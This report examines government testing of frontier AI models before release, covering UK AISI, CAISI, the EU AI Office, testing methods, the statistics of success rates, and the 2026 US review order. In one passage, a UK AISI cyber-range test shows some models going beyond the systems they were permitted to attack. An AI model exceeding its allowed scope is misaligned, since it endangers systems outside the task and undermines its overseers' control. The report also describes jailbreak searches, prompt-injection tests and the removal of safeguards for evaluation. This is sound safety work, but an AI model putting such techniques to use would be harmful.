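# Government testing of frontier AI before release, and whether it slows civilian AI and helps rivals

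## Government evaluation bodies and their powers

Government evaluation bodies are technical units that test the most capable AI models and report on what they can do and how well their safeguards hold. The two best known are Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which belongs to the Commerce Department and became CAISSI in autumn 2026. Both go back to November 2023, rely on companies to provide models voluntarily, and often test models before release. Neither can forbid a release, but the European Commission can have a model restricted in or removed from the EU market under powers that took effect on August 2, 2026.

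In the same year, the United States moved from informal testing agreements to a voluntary review of up to 30 days, and Congress began to consider making review compulsory. These changes made a specialised branch of software testing the subject of a political dispute about delay and competition with China.

### Models, release and internal use

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) says its working rule is to test systems likely to match or beat the current best on general-purpose tasks. It uses the computing power used in training as a rough predictor, since capability tends to rise with it. AISI acknowledges that this rule could miss other risky systems. One likely example is a narrow model that is good at one dangerous task and mediocre at everything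 else.

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can download and run. The developer of a closed model keeps the parameters on its own servers and sells access through an app or a programming interface. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces, favours open weights because they let start-ups avoid depending on a single supplier, businesses and governments keep sensitive data in house, and academics run experiments that need the parameters. But open weights also limit any power to stop a model after release. A developer can switch off a closed model for every customer at once, but it cannot recall copies of an open-weight model that others have downloaded. Testing an open-weight model after release can still show what it does, but can no longer keep it from the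 public.

Release means offering a model to the public or to customers. Developers also use their models themselves before release, or without ever releasing them, which is called internal deployment. If a review starts only when a company prepares to release a model, the company's staff may already have been using it for some time. Capabilities also change after release. UK AISI's testers have suggested testing at intervals throughout a model's life: when it exceeds the previous best performance during training, when the developer adds a tool such as web search, and when outsiders find a new way to get better performance from it. Testing before release, called pre-deployment evaluation, is one stage in that process.

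### Testing, advice, stopping and preclearance

Much of the public argument runs together four different things that a government can do about an unreleased model.

A government team measures, for instance, how far a model can carry out a cyberattack by itself, or how easily a user can get past its safeguards with prompts. The findings are not binding and do not certify the model. UK AISI's testers wrote that the science is too young for independent evaluations to give confident assurance that a particular system is safe.

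Testers use their findings to advise the developer, ministers or allied governments. The AI Safety Institute (2024), as UK AISI was then called, gave companies feedback without guaranteeing its accuracy and disclaimed responsibility for what they released. Advice can still have large effects. It may lead a company to strengthen a safeguard or delay a model's release by a week.

An emergency power lets the state stop a particular model but otherwise leaves companies free to release what they like. The United States used one in 2026, when the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, two models made by Anthropic. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI, which is part of the same department, seems to have tested the model only days before it went offline. The results apparently had little influence on the decision, which came out of a contest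 among the president's advisers. This account rests partly on unnamed sources.

Under preclearance, or licensing, nobody may release a model until a government body has approved it. The usual example is American medical-device law, which requires makers of AI-based devices to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence of safety and efficacy by one of three routes. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, counts more than 1,250 such devices with marketing authorisation by early 2025, about three quarters of them for radiology. Most are narrow systems whose performance FDA reviewers can still assess, and none was a generative AI device, so they are much easier to evaluate than a frontier model.

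If an agency is slow or short of staff, a model is released by default under an emergency power but held back under preclearance. Objections about delay therefore apply most strongly to preclearance, and objections about missed dangers to arrangements in which release is the default. In practice, the distinction can blur. Transformer reports that the US administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in 2026, when frontier companies had no legal duty to listen to CAISI.

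### The two institutes from 2023 to 2025

Rishi Sunak's government launched the British institute on November 2, 2023, during the international AI Safety Summit it hosted at Bletchley Park. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the launch made the existing Frontier AI Taskforce a permanent body.

The UK government's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), sets out the institute's mission: to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. Ministers wanted a state body for three reasons: developers tested their own models to no common standard; most testing happened inside those companies, where outsiders could not verify the results; and tests bearing on national security require sensitive knowledge that only governments hold. The institute was to run evaluations, do basic safety research and pass information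 between companies, governments and the public. Its evaluations would start with four areas: capabilities that criminals or attackers could use, such as help with cybercrime or biological and chemical weapons; effects on society, including bias and manipulation; the strength of safeguards; and loss of control, meaning a model's ability to deceive its operators, copy itself or resist correction.

The same paper set limits on the institute's role that still hold. The institute "is not a regulator", would not designate any system as safe, and would not be responsible for release decisions. The government also conceded that evaluations might not reveal the full extent of a model's capabilities, but hoped they would provide an early warning.

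The United States announced its institute in the same week, just after President Biden signed an executive order on AI. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) announced that the new body would be part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal laboratory for measurement and technical standards. This partly explains the institute's focus on standards. It was to develop them for the safety, security and testing of models and for authenticating AI-generated content, and to provide environments where researchers could test for emerging risks.

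An institute without a right of access depends on companies' consent. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* records that on August 29, 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum setting up a framework for access to their major new models before and after public release. The institute planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies, working closely with its British counterpart, with which it had already begun joint testing. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, describes the memoranda as not legally binding. A company that withheld a model would therefore have broken its commitment without facing legal consequences.

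Both governments renamed their institutes in 2025 and dropped the word "safety". The British change came first, on February 14, when the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced the AI Security Institute in Munich. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would concentrate on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would work on the crimes with the Home Office. The institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle also said that its work "won't change", which is hard to reconcile with dropping the focus on bias. Bias was part of one of the four areas in the founding paper, and a year earlier the institute had published an experiment on it. The testers asked a model for career advice on behalf of a teenager who liked French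 and history. The model recommended diplomacy 93 percent of the time when the parents were affluent and 13 percent of the time when they were less affluent.

The institute continued its weapons and cyber work, and it remained interested in models that might be dangerous even if nobody intended harm. In a statement in February 2025, a minister told Parliament that risks could come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them, and that the institute would test models from anywhere, open or closed (Parallel Parliament, *Monday 24th February 2025*, 2025).

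The American change went further in tone. President Trump had already rescinded the Biden order. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (June 3, 2025), Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* nonetheless judges that the core function stayed largely the same. CAISI would make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The examples did not include loss of control, which the British had named from the start.

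CAISI's new duties were to assess adversaries' AI systems, look for backdoors in them, track the spread of other countries' models, and report on the state of international competition. It was also to serve as industry's main contact in the government and to guard American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. This gave the body that tests American models a duty to represent the companies that make them, at least abroad.

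The AI Action Plan followed in July 2025 and gave CAISI the lead in evaluating frontier systems for national-security risks, in partnership with developers and with agencies that have expertise in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons. The administration reasoned that because America leads in AI, the dangers found in American models are probably a preview of what adversaries will have before long, so testing domestic models also helps predict the risks from foreign ones. The plan gave CAISI other jobs too, including evaluating Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points and helping federal agencies run their own evaluations.

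The plan called the decision of whether and how to release an open or closed model "fundamentally up to the developer", but added that regulators should, over time, explore using evaluations when they apply existing law. According to the law firm Steptoe's *National Security and the AI Action Plan*, CAISI cannot issue regulations, but its findings could prompt action by an agency that can.

### What each body can compel

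At the end of 2025 CAISI therefore had many tasks but no legal power to make an unwilling company cooperate. Google, Microsoft and xAI also signed up in May 2026, but Tom's Hardware notes that the centre still lacked permanent legal standing. UK AISI has no regulatory powers either, though it appears to have more influence. Transformer reports that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. Published findings are an imperfect measure, since Transformer also reports that the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments in June 2026. Still, an evaluation body can evidently be useful to a developer that wants its help, even without the power to compel testing.

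The European Commission, by contrast, enforces a statute. Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has placed duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, wherever they are based. Providers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce what the Act calls systemic risks. According to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, they must also notify the Commission once they know they are developing such a model. The Commission can therefore learn of a model well before its release. Its AI Office could only talk with providers during the first year, but since August 2, 2026 it has been able to compel them to comply.

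Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, sets out the steps:

1. Under Article 91 of the Act, the office can demand technical documents, summaries of training data and reports on the model.
2. If these do not suffice, or if a scientific panel raises an alert about systemic risk, Article 92 allows the office to evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts. The provider has to give access, which can extend to source code.
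3. Under Article 93 the office can require the provider to comply with its duties or reduce a risk, and in the extreme case to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider can head this off by offering commitments, which the Commission may then make binding.

Companies that don't comply can be fined up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Christoph estimates that the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed 9 billion euros. The AI Office has said that it prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues", and Wilson Sonsini expects it to use its formal powers if those fail (*EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026).

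The Next Web reports that the Commission can demand to evaluate a model before its release in the region. Providers do not need preclearance, however, and may release a model unless the Commission acts to prevent it. In the terms used above, the Commission has a right to test and a power to stop, and providers have a duty to give early notice.

Other countries have followed the British and American pattern. The Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety* lists Singapore among the first three governments to set up a national AI testing body. Japan and South Korea belong with Britain, the United States and the EU to an international network that works on shared evaluation methods. The table compares the bodies whose powers are clearest and includes the FDA as an example of preclearance outside frontier AI.

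| Body | Can it compel access? | Can it stop a model? | Before or after release? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | No, voluntary agreements | No | Both | NIST; Transformer |
| UK AISI | No, voluntary cooperation | No | Both | AI Safety Institute; Transformer |
| US Commerce Department, by export control | Not a testing power | Yes, as with Mythos and Fable | After, in that case | Transformer |
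| European Commission | Yes, since August 2, 2026 | Yes, by restriction, withdrawal or recall | Notice during development; no approval needed for release | European Commission; Christoph |
| FDA, for medical devices | Yes, makers must submit evidence | Yes, no sale without authorisation | Before, with recalls after | Rost |

Critics of government testing before release say it slows the civilian use of AI and helps rivals, because useful frontier models reach the public late while Chinese and open-weight developers carry on without waiting. Supporters of compulsory testing answer that some dangers must be found before a model is released, and that a company under commercial pressure cannot be the only judge of them. Others want government experts to keep testing models early and telling developers what they find, but without the power to block a release.

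## How a government body tests an unreleased model

CAISI and UK AISI have no right to see an unreleased model, so every test begins with an agreement. CAISI's memoranda with frontier companies give it access to their models, a confidential exchange of results and a waiver of the company's terms of service, according to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026). Without the waiver, testers would violate those terms by trying to break a model's safeguards. The agreements that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026 also support testing in classified environments, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased.

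Outsiders rarely see the exact terms. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says that developers usually give outside assessors access through one-off contracts, and can strongly influence when a test takes place, what it covers and what the testers publish. A company can also withhold a model from an institute, as Anthropic reportedly did with UK AISI before launching Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 (ITPro, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). The institute could still find problems later, but according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, it missed the period when Anthropic could still change the safeguards before launch.

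### Forms of access

The simplest form of access is the programming interface that customers use, which lets testers see how the finished product behaves. But if the product refuses a dangerous request, testers still don't know whether the model could have carried it out for someone who got past the safeguards.

The AI Security Institute therefore asks for a "helpful-only" version as well, one that lacks the usual training to refuse harmful requests. It also wants to switch the surrounding filters on and off and to fine-tune the model (train it further on a narrow task). NIST says that developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the company gave both bodies versions ranging from completely unprotected to fully protected. Testers use the unprotected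 version to measure what the model can do and the protected one to measure how well the safeguards hold.

Testers also need information from the company. UK AISI wants to talk regularly with the engineers who know the model best and to see the company's test results so it can compare them with its own. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company gave UK AISI prototypes of its safeguards, its internal policy on biological misuse and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. Brundage and colleagues propose that companies also show auditors how they train their models and allocate computing power. The accounts by OpenAI and Anthropic describe safeguards in some detail but don't mention sharing training data or methods.

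Both the developer and the testers have secrets to protect. A company that records the testers' prompts could train a later model on them, and that model would get a misleadingly good score. UK AISI therefore asks companies to guarantee that they will not log its tests. The institute also gives each major company and each pre-deployment test a code name, and restricts information to staff who need it.

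### Choosing the risks

UK AISI starts with what it calls risk modelling, which means working out the steps by which a model's abilities could lead to real harm, such as an attack on critical infrastructure. The testers then look for abilities that would remove an obstacle to one of those steps. If the worry is an inexperienced attacker, the prompts should look like ones such a person would write. When a direct test would be dangerous, as with a biological weapon, the testers use a harmless task that requires similar skills, and have to show that it is a fair substitute.

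A private laboratory can hire virologists and hackers, but it normally can't read classified intelligence on what hostile groups are attempting. A good test of weapons knowledge may also have to stay secret. Governments have staff with security clearances and agencies that already work on these threats. Anthropic, for instance, worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American nuclear arsenal, on a filter that detects attempts to misuse its models for nuclear purposes.

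In the United States, a taskforce called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) brings this expertise together. CAISI's predecessor set it up in November 2024, and CAISI now chairs it. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the first members were the Defense Department, including the National Security Agency; the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security, including its cybersecurity agency; and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part. They develop tests and assess risks jointly, and the taskforce passes findings to the parts of government that can use them.

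CAISI also gets help from private organisations. NIST lists research agreements with METR, RAND, SecureBio and others, some of which give CAISI access to unpublished benchmarks.

Testers do much of their work before they receive the model. UK AISI documents the tasks, the scoring and the form of the report in advance, a practice called preregistration. This saves time and makes it harder to choose a convenient method after seeing the results. But *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report by the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for frontier developers, cautions that testers often discover the flaws in an experiment only while running it, so a fixed plan is sometimes undesirable.

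### The main kinds of test

A question set measures knowledge and problem-solving in a field such as virology or chemistry. Another model usually grades the answers using a rubric written by experts, and the testers check its grades against human ones. Question sets cover many topics with few resources, but real users rarely ask a model a series of exam questions. UK AISI warns against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone.

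In an agent task, the model gets software tools and a goal, and works through many steps until it succeeds or reaches a limit. Many cyber tasks are "capture the flag" exercises, where the model must break into a computer system and find hidden text. A program can score the result because the model either finds the text or doesn't. UK AISI sorts its cyber tasks into four levels of difficulty, and a person would normally need at least ten years' experience to complete tasks at the highest level.

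These tasks test skills one at a time. A range is a simulated computer network in which the model must combine them into a complete attack. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes the two that UK AISI has built: a corporate network that requires 32 steps to take over and an industrial control system that requires seven. Testers must tell the model which systems it may attack. OpenAI reports that for a test in July 2026, UK AISI named the networks that the models could attack and several systems that were off limits. It also gave the models live internet access and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. In some cases models still went beyond the permitted scope, so a range test can itself create a security risk.

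A human-uplift trial measures how much a model improves people's performance on a task. One group attempts the task with the model's help, a second group uses ordinary resources such as internet search, and the difference between their results is the uplift. This comes closest to measuring what governments care about, which is whether the model makes a would-be attacker more capable, but the results are hard to interpret. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a trial's organisers remove obstacles that a real attacker would face, such as getting into a laboratory, and that a trial with few participants can miss a real effect. The forum suggests running such trials periodically instead of for every release.

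Tests of safeguards measure how much effort it takes to make a model do something it should refuse. Testers look especially for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works for many different harmful requests. OpenAI says that, towards the end of one collaboration, UK AISI could find universal jailbreaks only with sophisticated methods, and set off many automated warnings while doing so. An ordinary attacker would have found it even harder, because OpenAI had given the testers inside information and switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. CAISI also tests whether outsiders can hijack an AI agent by hiding instructions in the material it reads. It built an imitation office software suite with thousands of realistic files for these tests.

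The table gives rough durations. Most come from UK AISI's first year, when it described them as part of an arrangement it was still working towards.

| Kind of test | What it measures | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| Question sets | Knowledge and problem-solving | A few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting |
| Agent tasks and ranges | Ability to complete many steps without help | A few days if automated, one to two weeks with manual work |
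| Expert probing | Abilities that fixed questions may miss | One to several weeks |
| Tests of safeguards | Effort needed to get past the protections | One to several weeks; months if the developer makes changes and the testers try again |
| Human-uplift trials | How much the model improves people's performance | Several weeks |

UK AISI runs quick automated tests first and moves on to slower ones only if a result is surprising or worrying. This works if the quick tests rarely miss a dangerous ability, which the institute calls an open scientific question. Testing an earlier version of the model while the developer finishes the final one could also save time, but the Frontier Model Forum says methods for judging a finished model from an earlier version are not yet reliable.

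### Elicitation and the lower bound

Elicitation is the work testers do to get a model's best performance. They try different prompts and settings, give the model better tools, fine-tune it, or let it work longer. Sometimes they first have to fix basic problems. When the American and British institutes tested OpenAI's o1 in 2024, the version they received had trouble using tools and formatting its output. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, the testers changed their prompts and added simple ways for the model to recover from errors. NIST warned that a version better adapted to tools might do better on many of the tests.

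Test results also depend on computing power, which testers usually limit by the number of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8 percent of the tasks for the first time when the institute raised its limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A single run at the higher limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, but an evaluation needs many tasks and several runs of each. Every doubling of the limit raised the success rate by roughly the same amount, so each further gain cost about twice as much as the one before.

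A score is therefore a lower bound on what a model can do if its results were still improving when the test stopped. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the length of cyber task, in hours of expert work, that the best models complete 80 percent of the time. The estimate rises from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours when the token limit increases from 2.5 million to 50 million. A short test also leaves less time to try prompts and tools, while users have months to find better ones after release.

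However, every model stopped improving within its usual token limit on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations. Scores can also be too high, for instance if testers tune their prompts on the same tasks they use for scoring, so UK AISI keeps separate tasks for each purpose.

Testers can't try everything, so they have to decide how much elicitation is enough. The Frontier Model Forum proposes matching what a realistic attacker would do. A novice would use widely available tools, while a well-funded group might be able to remove a model's safety restrictions.

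### What three successes in ten attempts mean

UK AISI's test "The Last Ones" is a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, which UK AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours to complete. In 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts with a limit of 100 million tokens each (UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*).

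The observed success rate is 30 percent, but ten attempts are too few to pin down the true rate, meaning the share of successes over a very large number of attempts. The usual 95 percent interval for a success rate *p* in *n* attempts is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

which gives about 2 to 58 percent here. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that this formula works badly in small samples. They simulated tests for which they knew the true rate and counted how often the interval contained it. Even with 100 questions, the supposed 95 percent interval did so only 92.5 percent of the time. When a model fails every attempt, the formula gives an interval of zero width, as if the testers had proved that it could never succeed.

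Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, among others. With *z* = 1.96, it is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

This moves the centre of the interval towards one half, especially when there are few attempts. For 3 successes in 10 attempts, the interval is about 11 to 60 percent, so the model might finish the range only one time in nine, or more than half the time. If it had failed all ten attempts, the interval would have been 0 to 28 percent, so ten failures would not rule out a substantial success rate.

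The exact success rate matters little for some purposes, because a single success shows that the model can complete this attack, and an attacker may be able to try repeatedly. Ten independent attempts would succeed at least once about 69 percent of the time if the true rate were 11 percent, and about 97 percent of the time if it were 30 percent.

Comparisons between models need more data. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished the same range in 6 of 10 attempts. The interval for its success rate is about 31 to 83 percent, which overlaps widely with the earlier version's. If the two versions were equally able and had nine successes between them in 20 attempts, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 37 percent of the time. The better evidence of improvement is that the later version also finished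 the industrial range, which no model had done before.

The first version completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. Three of its ten attempts reached the end, so the seven that failed must have averaged about 18 steps, which is more than half.

These intervals don't measure how the model would do on a different network, because all ten attempts used the same range. That range differs from real networks in important ways. It had no defenders responding to the attack and no defensive software, and the model was not penalised for actions that would set off an alarm. UK AISI had also told the model to attack and given it access to the network. On a real network, a failed first attempt might alert the defenders and make a second one much harder.

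UK AISI concluded that the model could at least attack small, weakly defended business systems by itself once someone had given it access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The result may therefore overstate what the model could do against a company with good security. It may also understate what the model could do on this range, because the model was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens.

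### The report and the developer's response

The testers report to the developer, if possible before release. In the o1 test, OpenAI received the findings before releasing the model. Longer collaborations can involve many rounds of reports. UK AISI and OpenAI met roughly weekly between May and August 2025, and the institute submitted more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI responded by changing its products, correcting how it enforced its policies and retraining some of its filters. CAISI found a separate problem in ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI fixed within one business day. Anthropic says that one discovery by government testers led it to restructure its safeguards instead of just blocking that attack.

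These accounts come mostly from the companies, which have an interest in showing that voluntary cooperation works. But the accounts describe specific faults and repairs, and NIST cited them as examples of security improvements that followed from CAISI's work.

Under the voluntary agreements, the developer decides what to do with a report. It can change the safeguards or the release date, and it can also offer the model to a few trusted partners while testing continues. The Frontier Model Forum considers this limited release low-risk when the main worry is misuse by people with few resources.

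The public learns less, and usually later. The institutes published their joint findings on o1 on December 18, 2024, 13 days after the model's release. The findings included only the American biological results because UK AISI chose not to publish its own.

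## United States rules on review before release in 2026

On May 5, 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined OpenAI and Anthropic in letting CAISI test their models before release. The arrangement remained voluntary.

Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), published the same day, describes the White House preparing to act as gatekeeper for the most powerful models, 15 months after President Trump had set out to free AI from government constraints. The reason was a new class of models that could find security flaws in software very quickly. Anthropic had kept one of them, Mythos, from the public. According to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, the company announced in April that selected partners would get the model first so that they could strengthen their defences before its wider release. The administration's later rules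 follow a similar sequence but begin with a government review.

### The draft that Trump withdrew

On May 21 Trump withdrew a draft executive order on reviewing models before release. CBS News reports that he cancelled the signing because he was worried about slowing innovation. Press reports agree that the draft included a 90-day review, but differ on whether companies would have had to take part.

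Tech Jack Solutions, a technology site, describes the review as mandatory. It also repeats reports, which the White House had not confirmed, that OpenAI and Anthropic wanted a 14-day window, and that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks lobbied Trump directly before he withdrew the draft. The site was summarising other outlets' reporting, so its description doesn't establish whether the draft made the review mandatory.

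If the draft order made review mandatory, Trump made it voluntary in the final order; otherwise, he mainly shortened it. The final order's 30-day period is a third as long as the draft's and about twice as long as the two companies reportedly wanted. These comparisons are rough because the final period ends when selected partners receive the model, while the earlier proposals may have counted back from public release.

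### The order of June 2

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2. The law firm Lewis Brisbois calls it a notable departure for an administration that had resisted proposals it thought might hold back AI. The order is mostly about cyber defence. Section 2 creates a clearinghouse to find software vulnerabilities and distribute patches. It also directs the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools, including the most capable AI models where appropriate.

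Section 3, on review, serves the same purpose, because a model that finds flaws for attackers can also find them for defenders, who benefit most if they get the model first. The section gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA 60 days to produce a classified test of models' cyber abilities and a voluntary framework for working with developers. A model that passes a threshold on the test becomes a "covered frontier model".

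The director of the NSA sets that threshold, but the text, read strictly, leaves it to "the Federal Government" to determine whether a particular model meets it. In practice the director has most of the control either way, since the threshold determines which models count. The director must consult several other officials, but none from NIST, CAISI's parent body. The agencies have to consult NIST only on the design of the test and the framework, and the order does not mention CAISI. The AI Action Plan had given CAISI the lead in such evaluations less than a year earlier, so the order also matters for the rivalry between agencies. However, the order does not cancel CAISI's own agreements, and CAISI can still use those to test for biological and chemical risks.

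For a developer that takes part, the process has three steps:

1. The developer asks the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model.
2. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the date on which it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government together select the trusted partners, which get the model early to help secure critical infrastructure.

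News reports often shorten the second step to "30 days before release", which makes the process sound quicker than it may be. If a developer plans to give a model to trusted partners on September 1, the government could have access from August 2. If the partners then need four weeks to repair their systems, the public gets the model on September 29, 58 days after the government did. The order doesn't limit how long the partners can have the model before the public does. But not all of those 58 days would be delay caused by the review, since the developer might have spent much of that time anyway on its own tests or its own limited release, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

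The 30 days are a maximum, and the developer's plans determine when they end. The order does not require the government to finish its tests or report to the developer in that time, and it does not make release depend on the results. It also does not specify what happens when a developer wants to skip the trusted partners and release a model directly to the public.

Section 3(c) rules out reading "this section" as authority for a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* states more generally that the order authorises no such requirement. That is accurate, but it covers only what officials may do under the order. Congress could still pass a licensing law. Under section 5, agencies keep the powers they already have under other laws, such as export control,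 and the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. A company that felt coerced would therefore have to sue under some other law.

### The unpublished framework

The 60 days ended on Saturday, August 1. On Monday, August 3, a White House official told the press that the agencies had completed the framework by the deadline. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, and the official said the administration was also talking to many more companies. On August 4, officials went through the framework with industry staff at the White House. Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) later reported that officials did not let attendees scan or photograph it, so even companies at the meeting were largely relying on memory.

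The White House does not plan to publish the framework. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) attributes this to three unnamed people, and Forlini (2026) reported the same on the day of the meeting. Some later accounts, including one by Blaze Media (2026), call the framework classified. The order classifies only the testing process, though Axios reports that the threshold is also classified. The official who spoke to Axios on August 3 treated the framework as unclassified, but said that did not oblige the administration to broadcast it. The White House could therefore publish the framework without declassifying anything.

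Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), which relies on unnamed people briefed on the meetings. The White House has confirmed that it exists and is voluntary, but has not confirmed the details in the right-hand column of this table.

| Question | Order of June 2 | Framework, as Axios reports it |
|---|---|---|
| Which models count? | Those whose cyber abilities pass a classified threshold | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national-security risks |
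| What about open models? | The order makes no distinction | The framework excludes them |
| What does the government receive, and when? | Covered models, up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | A version as close to public release as possible, for a 30-day review |
| Who carries out the review? | The order names no single reviewer | Officials from various parts of the administration |
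| How must reviewers protect the model? | Rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property, which the framework was to supply | High-security storage and detailed logs of who uses the model |
| Who are the trusted partners? | Developers and the government select them together | Unclear, including whether foreign governments qualify |

The two definitions of a covered model do not match. The order covers only cyber abilities, and *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the tests as assessments of what a model can do in an attack. The framework's "national-security risks" could also include help with biological weapons. Axios's sources said that the framework does not clearly define these risks or "state-of-the-art". A month later, one source told Axios that the government was in effect assuming companies would know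 when they were building a new frontier model. That may be enough for the few companies that regularly lead, but it is much less help to a company approaching the frontier for the first time, which can't look up the threshold and may not have been at the meeting. Fortune (2026) reports that much of the industry still didn't know which models the framework included or who the trusted partners were.

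Because the request is for nearly finished models, testers can learn more about what the public will get than they would from earlier versions. But if they find a serious fault, the developer has little time to fix it before the planned release.

#### Who loses access during the review

One reported provision could burden developers. Axios wrote that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the 30-day review, but didn't say whose employees. Blaze Media takes this to mean the staff of AI companies. If so, a participating company would have to restrict its own use of its best model for up to a month, including for research and programming.

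The sentence could equally refer to government staff. Axios follows it with the requirements for secure storage and access logs, and the order calls for rules on insider risk to protect models while the government has access to them. A company handing over one of its most valuable products would want those limits on officials. Without the text, neither reading is certain, and the evidence for a restriction on developers is too weak to count it as a known drawback of the review.

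#### The exemption for open models

The exclusion of open models is better supported. Axios reports it, citing several people, as does *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). According to Axios, the framework also states that nothing in it should be interpreted as restricting open models after their release.

That statement alone would still allow the government to review an open model before release, but the definition of a covered model rules this out because it includes only closed models. The exemption therefore leaves out the models for which review before release matters most, since nobody can recall an open model once it is released. However, the administration has favoured open models since the AI Action Plan, and a voluntary scheme would do little about foreign ones. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*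 (2026), Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said the framework was never the right tool for Chinese models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen, and that restricting their use was a separate fight about access and government purchasing. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, argued that the exemption could help Chinese open-source companies.

### How voluntary the review is

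No federal law punishes a company for declining the review. In *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, describes the federal approach as largely voluntary and led by industry. A company might still feel that it has to accept the government's invitation, because the government has other ways to help or hurt it.

Export control is the clearest of these. Companies that saw the Commerce Department use it against two Anthropic models in June have a reason to let officials examine their next models early. The reported delay to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is another reason. The government also helps choose the trusted partners, so a developer outside the framework has no say in which organisations get early access under it. A person familiar with the discussions told Axios that the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces".

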